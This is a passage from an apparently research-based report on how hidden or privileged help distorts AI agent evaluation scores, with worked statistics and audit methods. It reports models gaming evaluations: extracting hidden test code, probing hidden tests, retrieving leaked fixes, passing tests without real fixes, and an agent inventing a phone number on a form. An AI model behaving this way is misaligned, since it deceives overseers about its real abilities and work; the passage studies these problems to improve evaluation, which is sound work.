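- OpenAI's own Codex scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's, with an estimate below one hour, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical.
- A budget of more than 5 million tokens per attempt helped only modestly, and METR allowed 32 million.

METR treated the benchmark result as a rough upper bound on real-world ability because agents had rarely done as well in real settings as on its tasks. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve them drastically. METR did not independently verify these assurances.

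OpenAI gave evaluators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals and let them read its raw reasoning. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that such a "railfree" model has neither external guardrails nor the learned tendency to refuse. Testing such a version is a good way to find out what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

The measurement still failed, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same simple scaffold. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another it used trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. It had found an oracle that the evaluators didn't mean to provide. METR (2026) gives three estimates:

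| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Scoring a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut, while scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR therefore relied largely on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the general trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by contrast, the choice of how to score cheating had changed the estimate by about an hour.

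Companies also raise the model's budget. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". More effort makes an underestimate less likely, but the scaffold can matter more, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

### Networks without defenders

The UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview helped the agent in a different way, by giving it no opponent. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

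Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and finished 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI had told Mythos to attack and given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and it lacked defensive software that is common in real companies. The agent was not penalized for setting off alarms, whereas a real intruder who tries hundreds of passwords may be locked out within minutes.

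AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had got it inside, but that the test couldn't establish whether it could attack well-defended ones. As a measure of performance against well-defended networks, the score is assisted because the defences were missing. The three successes are weak evidence that Mythos would beat active defenders, whereas a model that failed every time would be very unlikely to beat them with the same budget. The budget matters because Mythos was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

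Mythos also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which ends in an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so the failure provides almost no evidence about its ability to attack the equipment. Starting Mythos after that stage, as the milestone method does, would have tested that ability directly.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By then, AISI was building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder.

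### A human trial in biology

In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that most evaluations involving people use them only to grade a model's answers. Such tests miss what a person and a model could achieve together, because nobody asks follow-up questions or corrects the model's mistakes.

Anthropic ran an uplift trial on writing virology protocols as part of its safety tests of Mythos Preview. One group of participants used the model, while a control group had only the internet. The score was the number of critical failures in the protocols. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, gives averages of 4.3 with Mythos, 6.6 with Opus 4.6, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 11.6 for the control group. No participant produced a complete protocol.

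The difference of 7.3 failures between the Mythos group and the control group is the human equivalent of an assistance gap, and it suggests that the model helped considerably. The differences between models are harder to interpret because people using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using the older Opus 4.5, which could be due to variation among participants. The lack of a complete protocol is some evidence that similar people would not succeed with Mythos, but it is weaker evidence about people with more expertise or time, who could add help that the trial didn't include.

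### When a person may step in

Open-world evaluations, which give an agent a long task in a real setting, often allow people to help while the agent works. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this help is justified because such tests should show the best an agent can do, as an early warning of abilities that may soon be common. Clearing obstacles such as CAPTCHAs by hand is feasible in a test with one task but would be impractical in a benchmark with hundreds.

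Their App Store trial needed five interventions. Four were due to Apple's rules or faulty infrastructure, such as a security prompt that software is not allowed to answer and a crash in the scaffold. The fifth was the reminder about the credentials. The researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. They also told it that it could freely hand over tasks like CAPTCHAs, because they worried that it would otherwise avoid asking even when it should.

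This may be why the agent made up a phone number instead of asking for one when Apple's form requested it. The researchers found out only when they read the logs.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording exactly when, why and how a person steps in. A useful entry would give the time, the obstacle, the exact words or action the person supplied, and the reason for blaming the agent or the environment. People can disagree about which was at fault. The researchers counted the crash as an infrastructure fault, but say this was a judgement call, and they published the full logs so that others can challenge it. They also recommend a second program that watches the agent and flags problems as they happen.

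One success doesn't establish a success rate, even if it is carefully recorded. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting how often an agent succeeds for a given budget where that is affordable. Their own trial cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Most of the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review.

### False alarms and missed dangers

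An overestimate can lead a company to delay a harmless model or to restrict it needlessly. An underestimate can lead it to release a dangerous one without safeguards. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, precautions are worthwhile when:

p × cost of a missed danger > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If missing a danger would do 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions make sense once the probability of danger exceeds about 1%. In that case, an evaluator should prefer a test that errs towards too much help. For a company choosing software to sort its invoices, the two errors may be about equally harmful, and a test that gives too much help would lead it to make a bad purchase.

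Anthropic acted on this reasoning in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the company did so because tests could not rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help with weapons, although they had not proved that the model was dangerous.

Caution has drawbacks for ordinary users. A year later, Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 routed many biology questions to the older Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. But Anthropic was no longer confident that the underlying model, Mythos 5, lacked the more serious abilities. It judged that the model did not cross its threshold for helping to make novel weapons, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

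Some evaluators add a safety buffer so that a test triggers a warning before the model reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes buffers measured in months or in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. A buffer has to cover better ways of eliciting the current model's capabilities as well as the arrival of the next model. In 2024, according to Phuong, DeepMind raised its models' scores on dangerous-capability tests by about 30% within a few weeks of trying.

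## How to detect and correct the error

An evaluator who suspects that a score reflects privileged help can rerun the test without it, or look for signs of it in the records of earlier runs. If neither is possible, the evaluator can at least calculate a range for the unassisted score. All three methods depend on knowing what help the agent had.

### Listing the help

The list should include everything the agent can see, every tool it can call, all the feedback it receives and anything it can get from people. The evaluator marks each item as present in deployment, absent or uncertain. The list should also include anything that will be available in deployment but is missing from the test, since its absence can make the score too low.

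Suppose a company tests a customer-service agent that has to find a customer's order and refund it.

| Item | In the test | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Search and refund tools | Present | Present |
| Order number | Present | Uncertain: some customers leave it out |
| Message confirming that the agent has the right order | Present | Absent |
| The customer's earlier messages | Absent | Present |
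| A colleague who can answer questions | Absent | Uncertain |
| Step limit | 50 | 100 |

The confirmation message is privileged, and so is the order number when the customer leaves it out. The last three rows may make the test harder than the real job.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) includes a disclosure card that can serve as a template. It covers the time and step limits, the tools and the format of their error messages, how the scaffold shortens or stores the agent's history, when it retries or stops, what it logs, and how it checks the final answer. The card has no column for deployment, so the evaluator has to add one.

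Documentation can miss help that the software gives by accident, so a reliable list of that help has to come from the text the model received. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 task environments in a large training collection returned some form of the reference solution to the model. Most of these leaks came through feedback text, details attached to tool results, or error messages. In one set of coding tasks, every failed submission returned the name and status of each hidden test.

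### Removing items alone and together

Next, the evaluators run the same tasks with items removed. Suppose the company gets these results from 100 refund tasks:

| | No order number | Order number |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 30% | 60% |
| Confirmation | 50% | 62% |

Starting from the full set-up, removing the confirmation costs 2 points and removing the order number costs 12. That suggests the two are worth 14 points in total, but removing both costs 32. Each item makes up for the loss of the other, because an agent that learns when it has the wrong order can keep trying until it finds the right one. Statisticians call this an interaction effect:

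interaction = score with both − score with A only − score with B only + score with neither

Here the interaction is 62 − 60 − 50 + 30 = −18 points. A value of zero would mean that the two effects are additive.

Similarly, agents can switch from one source of a leaked answer to another. *Avalon-M1* describes coding tasks whose project history contained the real fix. In one audit after the researchers had removed the history, agents fetched the project or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Researchers who removed only the history could wrongly conclude that the agents had never depended on a leaked fix.

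Other items work only in combination. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds scaffolds for software-security agents. The researchers removed one component at a time from the scaffold it had built for a small model, Gemma-4-E4B. Removing two notes from the agent's memory lowered its score by 17.8 percentage points, and the losses from all the removals added up to far more than the scaffold's total gain. For instance, an instruction to stop only after a checking tool confirms the fix is of little use to an agent that can't reliably edit the code. When the researchers removed a tool, they also rewrote any instruction that named it to name an ordinary shell command instead. Otherwise the agent would have looked for a tool that no longer existed, which would have exaggerated the loss.

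Five items can be combined in 32 ways, which may be too many to test. A smaller design needs only 12 set-ups: everything present, everything absent, each item removed from the full set, and each item added to the empty one. If removing an item from the full set changes the score by much more or much less than adding it to the empty one, the item interacts with at least one other, and evaluators can then test the likely combinations.

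The budget should be the same in every set-up, though an equal budget can still affect the result. *Benchmarks as Software* found that switching OpenAI models from the company's Codex scaffold to Terminus-2 lowered their accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, because the models needed more time in Terminus-2. Evaluators can check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a lack of time by testing once at the budget that deployment will allow and once at a larger one.

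A model trained in one scaffold may also score lower in another partly because it has not yet adapted. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) points out that comparing scaffolds on a frozen model, one that gets no further training, penalises the new scaffold for a mismatch that training would remove. This comparison is right for a company that will use the model as it is, but it may be wrong for one that plans to retrain it.

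### Comparing results task by task

Running both set-ups on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because easy and hard tasks affect both scores equally. The assistance gap then depends only on the tasks where the outcome changed:

assistance gap = (tasks solved only with help − tasks solved only without it) / all tasks

Take the drop from 62% to 50% when the company removes the order number but keeps the confirmation. Suppose the agent solves 45 of the 100 tasks both times, 17 only with the number and 5 only without it. If b and c stand for the 17 and the 5, and n for the 100 tasks, the standard error is:

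√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error is about 4.5 points, so the 95% interval for the 12-point gap runs from about 3 to 21. If the company had used two different sets of 100 tasks, the interval would have run from about −2 to 26, and chance could have explained the whole drop. Under McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, the probability that a fair coin would split the 22 changed tasks at least as unevenly as 17 to 5 is less than 2%.

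Agents can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so each task also needs repeated runs. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) ran every combination of set-up and prompt ten times, always from the same starting files. Runs of the same task resemble each other, so running 100 tasks ten times each is not equivalent to running 1,000 tasks once. Evaluators should therefore average the runs of each task before comparing tasks.

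A small drop doesn't prove that an item is harmless, since the test may have been too small to detect its effect. To support the claim that the item is harmless, the evaluators have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin.

### When removing help changes the question

Changing a scaffold can also change the task or the way a program scores it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives a detailed example. The study tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 responses. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, which was within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points.

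In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part in a separate call and combines the answers. Most of the questions were multiple choice, but the splitting step usually dropped the options, so the model was answering an open question in those calls. Gringras recorded the text at each stage of 150 runs. The options appeared in 75 of the original questions, but no more than five times at any of the three stages where the model worked on a part.

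Gringras then put the options back. On 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe or correct answers directly, 157 in map-reduce and 186 with the options restored:

share of the loss recovered = (186 − 157) / (189 − 157) = 91%

The share was 40% for GPT-5.2, between 63% and 66% for two other models, and zero for Llama 4. The lost options therefore probably explain much of the drop for some models. Restoring them may not explain all of the recovery, because the restored version also included an instruction to consider them.

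In a separate experiment, five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice and open form. Scores were 19.6 points higher on the open questions in a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 9.2 points lower on those in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, a program scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen letter, while a language model judged the open ones. The format and the scorer changed together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

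Faulty scoring alone can also create a gap. During the project, a bug in the program that extracted answers produced a false difference of 48 points. Gringras found the error by reading the responses beside their scores. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the study, describes a joint exercise in which American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model on the same mathematics problems and got different results. The institutes traced the discrepancy to token limits and how their software read the answers.

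Gringras measured safety rather than success at long tasks, but a removal experiment with agents can go wrong in the same way. For example, if evaluators remove a page's list of elements, the agent may have to answer with coordinates instead of an element's number, and the drop in its score will include the effect of any trouble with the new format. Keeping the answer format and the scorer unchanged avoids this problem. If the format has to change, evaluators can also test the new format with the help still present.

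Averaging over models can also hide a scaffold's effects. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that effects can similarly cancel out across benchmarks. With the same scaffold, one model did worse than the baseline on a coding test and better on another test.

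### Auditing earlier runs

Removal experiments cost money, and evaluators can't always repeat an old test. They may still have its traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agent did. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, introduced HackDetect, a method for finding misleading scores in such records. For each suspicious event, a language model has to establish three links:

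- Exposure: the test made a shortcut available, such as a published solution or a readable answer file.
- Use: the agent used the shortcut.
- Misleading credit: the scorer rewarded the result as though it showed the intended ability.

In one task, the agent had to design an efficient network for sorting numbers. The best design was public, and the agent submitted it without any recorded search of its own. The scorer gave it full marks. All three links were present. If an agent opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it in its submission, the third link is missing, so HackDetect doesn't count the run. A faulty scorer is an exception. When a benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission, the score was misleading even though the agent had used no trick.

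The size of the effect is the "Mislead gap":

G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

G is the assistance gap for a shortcut, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks but could calculate G for only five cases, where it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The 1.00 came from the empty submission. In another case, the task was to work out which variables cause which, and the test happened to list causes before their effects. Using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The five cases were chosen because a comparison existed, so they can't be used to estimate an average for agent benchmarks.

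The lowest value, from a set of science questions called Frontier Science, is also less certain than it looks. Runs whose answers closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. The 0.447 is the difference between these averages, so part of it may come from other differences between the runs that found the paper and those that didn't.

The share of misleading runs ranged from 0% on five sets of traces to 67.0% on Frontier Science. The Frontier Science figure counts only runs that passed, of which 331 out of 494 were misleading. Those 331 runs were about 34% of all 960 attempts. Five of the other sets contained only runs that somebody had already found suspicious, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how common misleading runs are across the full benchmarks.

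The judge also makes mistakes. Shao and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 53 Frontier Science traces. Of the 31 runs it flagged as copying from the source, 29 were copies (a precision of 0.94), but it flagged only 29 of the 38 copies (a recall of 0.76). The true copying rate on that benchmark may therefore be higher than the audit found.

### Using a shortcut and needing it

An agent may use a shortcut on a task that it could have completed without one. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* measured how often agents that repair software used shortcuts and how well they scored when shortcuts were restricted. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro, and an automated audit found that it had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes. If it had needed the fix in all of those successes, its score would have fallen to about 32% without access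 to the fixes. When Jain removed the project history and blocked most of the internet, the score fell only to 73.0%.

The model could evidently have solved most of those tasks by itself. Subtracting every run that used a shortcut would have produced a far larger error than leaving the score unchanged. The 14.1-point drop may overstate the effect of the leaked fixes, because the block also cut off ordinary online documentation that a programmer's assistant might have.

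Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding agent. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on that benchmark, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the results don't seem to favour the company.

### Accidental leaks and deliberate help

HackDetect checks each run against the benchmark's own rules, so using a map that the rules provide doesn't count as a violation. Most of the help in robot and web tests is likewise deliberately built into the rules. Auditors can find it only by comparing the rules with the deployment conditions, which is the purpose of the list.

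Evaluators should close leaks, but they can keep deliberate help that serves a purpose, such as a perfect executor for a robot planner, as long as they label the score as assisted.

The people who submit an agent can also give it extra help. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* distinguishes "reward hacking", in which the model finds a loophole, from "cheating", in which the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about particular tasks. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Another had uploaded the folder of tests with its agent, which it said was an accident. A third company's agent had downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in its instruction file. The organisers removed the first two entries and set the third company's affected results to zero. They now require a trace for every successful run and use an AI judge to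 look for loopholes.

### Reading the transcripts

CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models, used language models to search its own transcripts, which are logs of an agent's messages and actions. It found that on Cybench, GPT-5 had solved tasks by finding answers or walkthroughs online three times, and o3 had done so once. On 498 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 had copied from a newer version of the code twice, and o4-mini had passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. People confirmed each case, but CAISI warns that the search may have missed others.

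Five tasks out of 498 would change a score by only 1 percentage point. Jain's much higher figure comes from a newer model on a different benchmark, so an audit that finds a small effect for one model is weak evidence about later models.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the centre searched transcripts for cheating. It began with AI reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and people then read the flagged passages and refined the rules. Several models reviewed each transcript, and their disagreements showed which rules were unclear. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, especially on hacking challenges, where the answer can be hidden in many ways.

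The same review can reveal undocumented help. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly favor either setup. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reviewed logs, found that one scaffold for customer-service tasks had leaked data to the agent, and excluded that scaffold's results.

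CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* introduces *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide that the centre wrote with the UK's AI Security Institute and other evaluators. Much of the guide's advice rests, by its own account, on informal experience. Researchers don't yet know how quickly automated reviewers become less reliable as transcripts get longer, or how much the reviewers' verdicts change when they reread the same logs. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of the transcripts that the reviewers passed, as well as those they flagged.

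### Checklists and disclosure

A checklist can catch some problems before anyone runs the test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part covers whether only an agent with the intended ability can complete a task, another covers whether a positive result means success, and the rest covers reporting. Its recommendations for benchmark designers include keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, clearing away files from earlier runs, and investigating agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones.

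Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with their tasks, seven had problems with their scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing beat an agent based on GPT-4o. It succeeded 38% of the time because some requests were impossible and the scorer accepted an empty reply as a refusal. The checklist would catch that mistake, but none of its checks on tasks and tools covers whether the agent will have the same inputs in real use, so a test with a supplied map or a marked target could pass them all.

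Readers can't make that comparison themselves if the paper leaves out the set-up. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit because they couldn't work out why two reports' scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. They scored papers from 0 to 1 on how well they disclosed five things: the benchmark's version, the scaffold, the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older tests without agents. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the software environment.

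The 0.38 measures missing information, not false claims. A single auditor assigned the scores, and some were debatable. The original SWE-bench paper, for example, got zero for its scaffold because it tested models without one, but another auditor might have marked the topic as not applicable. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers often can't tell from a benchmark paper what help an agent had.

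### Estimating a score that nobody measured

Suppose the company had never run its agent without the order number, and the model is no longer available. In old logs, the agent found the right order by itself in 40% of tasks. In a separate test, it completed 60% of tasks when it had the number. If the two abilities are independent, the unassisted score is 0.40 × 0.60 = 24%.

They may not be independent. Out of 100 tasks, the agent finds the order in 40 and can complete 60 once it has the right order. If all 40 are among the 60, it succeeds in 40 tasks. If the 40 are exactly the tasks that it can't complete even with the number, it succeeds in none. In general, when F is the share of tasks in which the agent finds the target and G is the share it completes when given the target:

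max(0, F + G − 1) ≤ unassisted score ≤ min(F, G)

With F = 0.4 and G = 0.6, the range is 0 to 40%. It would be narrower if both figures were higher. With G still at 0.6, an agent that found the order 80% of the time would score between 40% and 60%, and would score 48% if the two outcomes were independent.

The upper limit of 40% requires only that the agent can't succeed without finding the right order. That assumption can fail, as it did when AutoGPT attacked websites through easier flaws than the one in the description. The general formula also assumes that supplying the target never makes the agent perform worse, and that a target the agent finds itself is as useful as one it is given. The second assumption would fail if a long search used up the agent's steps. Only the 24% figure also requires independence.

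The true score is often higher than an estimate that treats the stages as independent, as it was for SeeAct on recorded web tasks, because tasks that are easy at one stage tend to be easy at the others.

Results for individual tasks can replace the guess. If the agent found the order in 40 of 100 tasks and completed 30 of those 40 when it had the number, the best estimate is 30%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 100 tasks, the 40% could be off by about 10 points in either direction.

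### Help that is available some of the time

The order number is neither always present in deployment nor always absent. If customers supply it in a share w of cases:

expected score = w × assisted score + (1 − w) × unassisted score

In the company's removal experiment, the agent scored 60% with the number and 30% without it, in both cases without the privileged confirmation. If a quarter of customers give the number, the expected score is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 30% = 37.5%. If the company knows only that the share is between 10% and 50%, the expected score is between 33% and 45%.

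This assumes that requests with an order number are otherwise as difficult as requests without one. But customers who give the number may also explain the problem better. If so, the company should measure the assisted score on requests that include the number and the unassisted score on requests that don't.

Real help can also be wrong. Suppose a tenth of the supplied numbers are wrong, and the agent succeeds in only 10% of those cases. The average score when a number is supplied falls from 60% to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%, and the expected score falls to 36.25%. Evaluators can measure the effect of wrong information by deliberately adding errors. In a similar test in the acoustics study, the agent received a memory entry that contradicted the correct information in the agent's files.

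### Restoring what the test left out

To correct an underestimate, evaluators instead add the tools, memory or budget that deployment will supply and run the tasks again. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a low pass rate alone doesn't show how much this would help.

Suppose the company gives its agent the customer's earlier messages and the full 100 steps. Its score rises from 30% to 36% without the order number and from 60% to 64% with it. If a quarter of customers supply the number, the expected score is 43%. The original test, with both kinds of help but only half the steps, gave 62%. Removing the privileged help without restoring the earlier messages and the full 100 steps would have given 37.5%, which is too low.

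Faulty tasks can also lower scores. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. After the researchers fixed them, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, and their ranking hardly changed.

Strict rules can also distort scores. In one hacking test, CAISI first told agents not to look up any additional information about a flaw. It later let them download the program's source code, since human researchers would normally do so, but still banned published attacks. For software tasks, CAISI now blocks the internet completely. This closes an important leak, but the score may understate the ability of a coding assistant that can read documentation online.

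### Why one discount doesn't fit every model

As the Pokémon runs suggested, an assistance gap applies only to the model it was measured on. In Jain's results, closing the leaks on SWE-bench Pro lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point, Opus 4.8's by 14.1 and Composer 2.5's by 20.7. Subtracting Opus 4.8's gap from Opus 4.6's score would have made Opus 4.6 look more than 13 points worse than it was. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led GPT-5.4 by 79.2% to 79.0% with the leaks open but trailed it by 3.6 points with them closed.

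Even for one model, the size of the gap depends on the prompt. Jain saw more attempts to find the fix when the instructions told the agent to work without stopping.

Gaps can also shrink as models improve. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared the Codex scaffold with a plain command line. Codex's advantage was 25% for GPT-5 but 4% for the newer GPT-5.4. In another comparison, the advantage from leaked answers grew between model generations, so nobody could have predicted both changes from the older models alone.

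### When to run a new test

A new test under deployment conditions is worth running when the estimated range includes both acceptable and unacceptable results. Sometimes a simpler measurement is enough. With the missing items restored, the refund agent's expected score ranges from 39% if 10% of customers give an order number to 50% if half of them do. If the company needs at least 45%, it can first count how many customers give the number, because the expected score reaches 45% when about a third do.

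The company needs a new test after changing the model, scaffold, tasks or scorer. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit after the same changes, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier agents missed.

Calculations are also a poor substitute when the set-up affects what an agent chooses to do. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary experiments by OpenAI on how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the finished product's scaffold and instructions than in the research test, a difference too large for any plausible discount to have predicted.

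Making a test more realistic doesn't always change its result. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) added system prompts, tool definitions and code from real use to automated tests of whether coding agents cheat. The average "realism win rate", a measure of how well the test conversations pass for real ones, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly.

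### Reporting a range with its conditions

A useful report gives the assisted and unassisted scores, the number of tasks and runs, the budget, the versions of the model and scaffold, and the date. It also separates measured results from calculated ones. The company could report that its agent completed 36% of 100 refund tasks without an order number and 64% with one, using the customer's earlier messages and up to 100 steps. It could add that it expects the agent to complete 39% to 50% of refund tasks in actual use if between 10% and 50% of customers supply the number.

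That range covers only the uncertainty about customers. Sampling error would widen it by several points at each end, and the company should say whether its figures include sampling error. If the company had calculated the unassisted score instead of measuring it, it should report the full range of 0 to 40% and the assumption behind it. It could also report 24% as the result of assuming independence, but it shouldn't report that figure alone.
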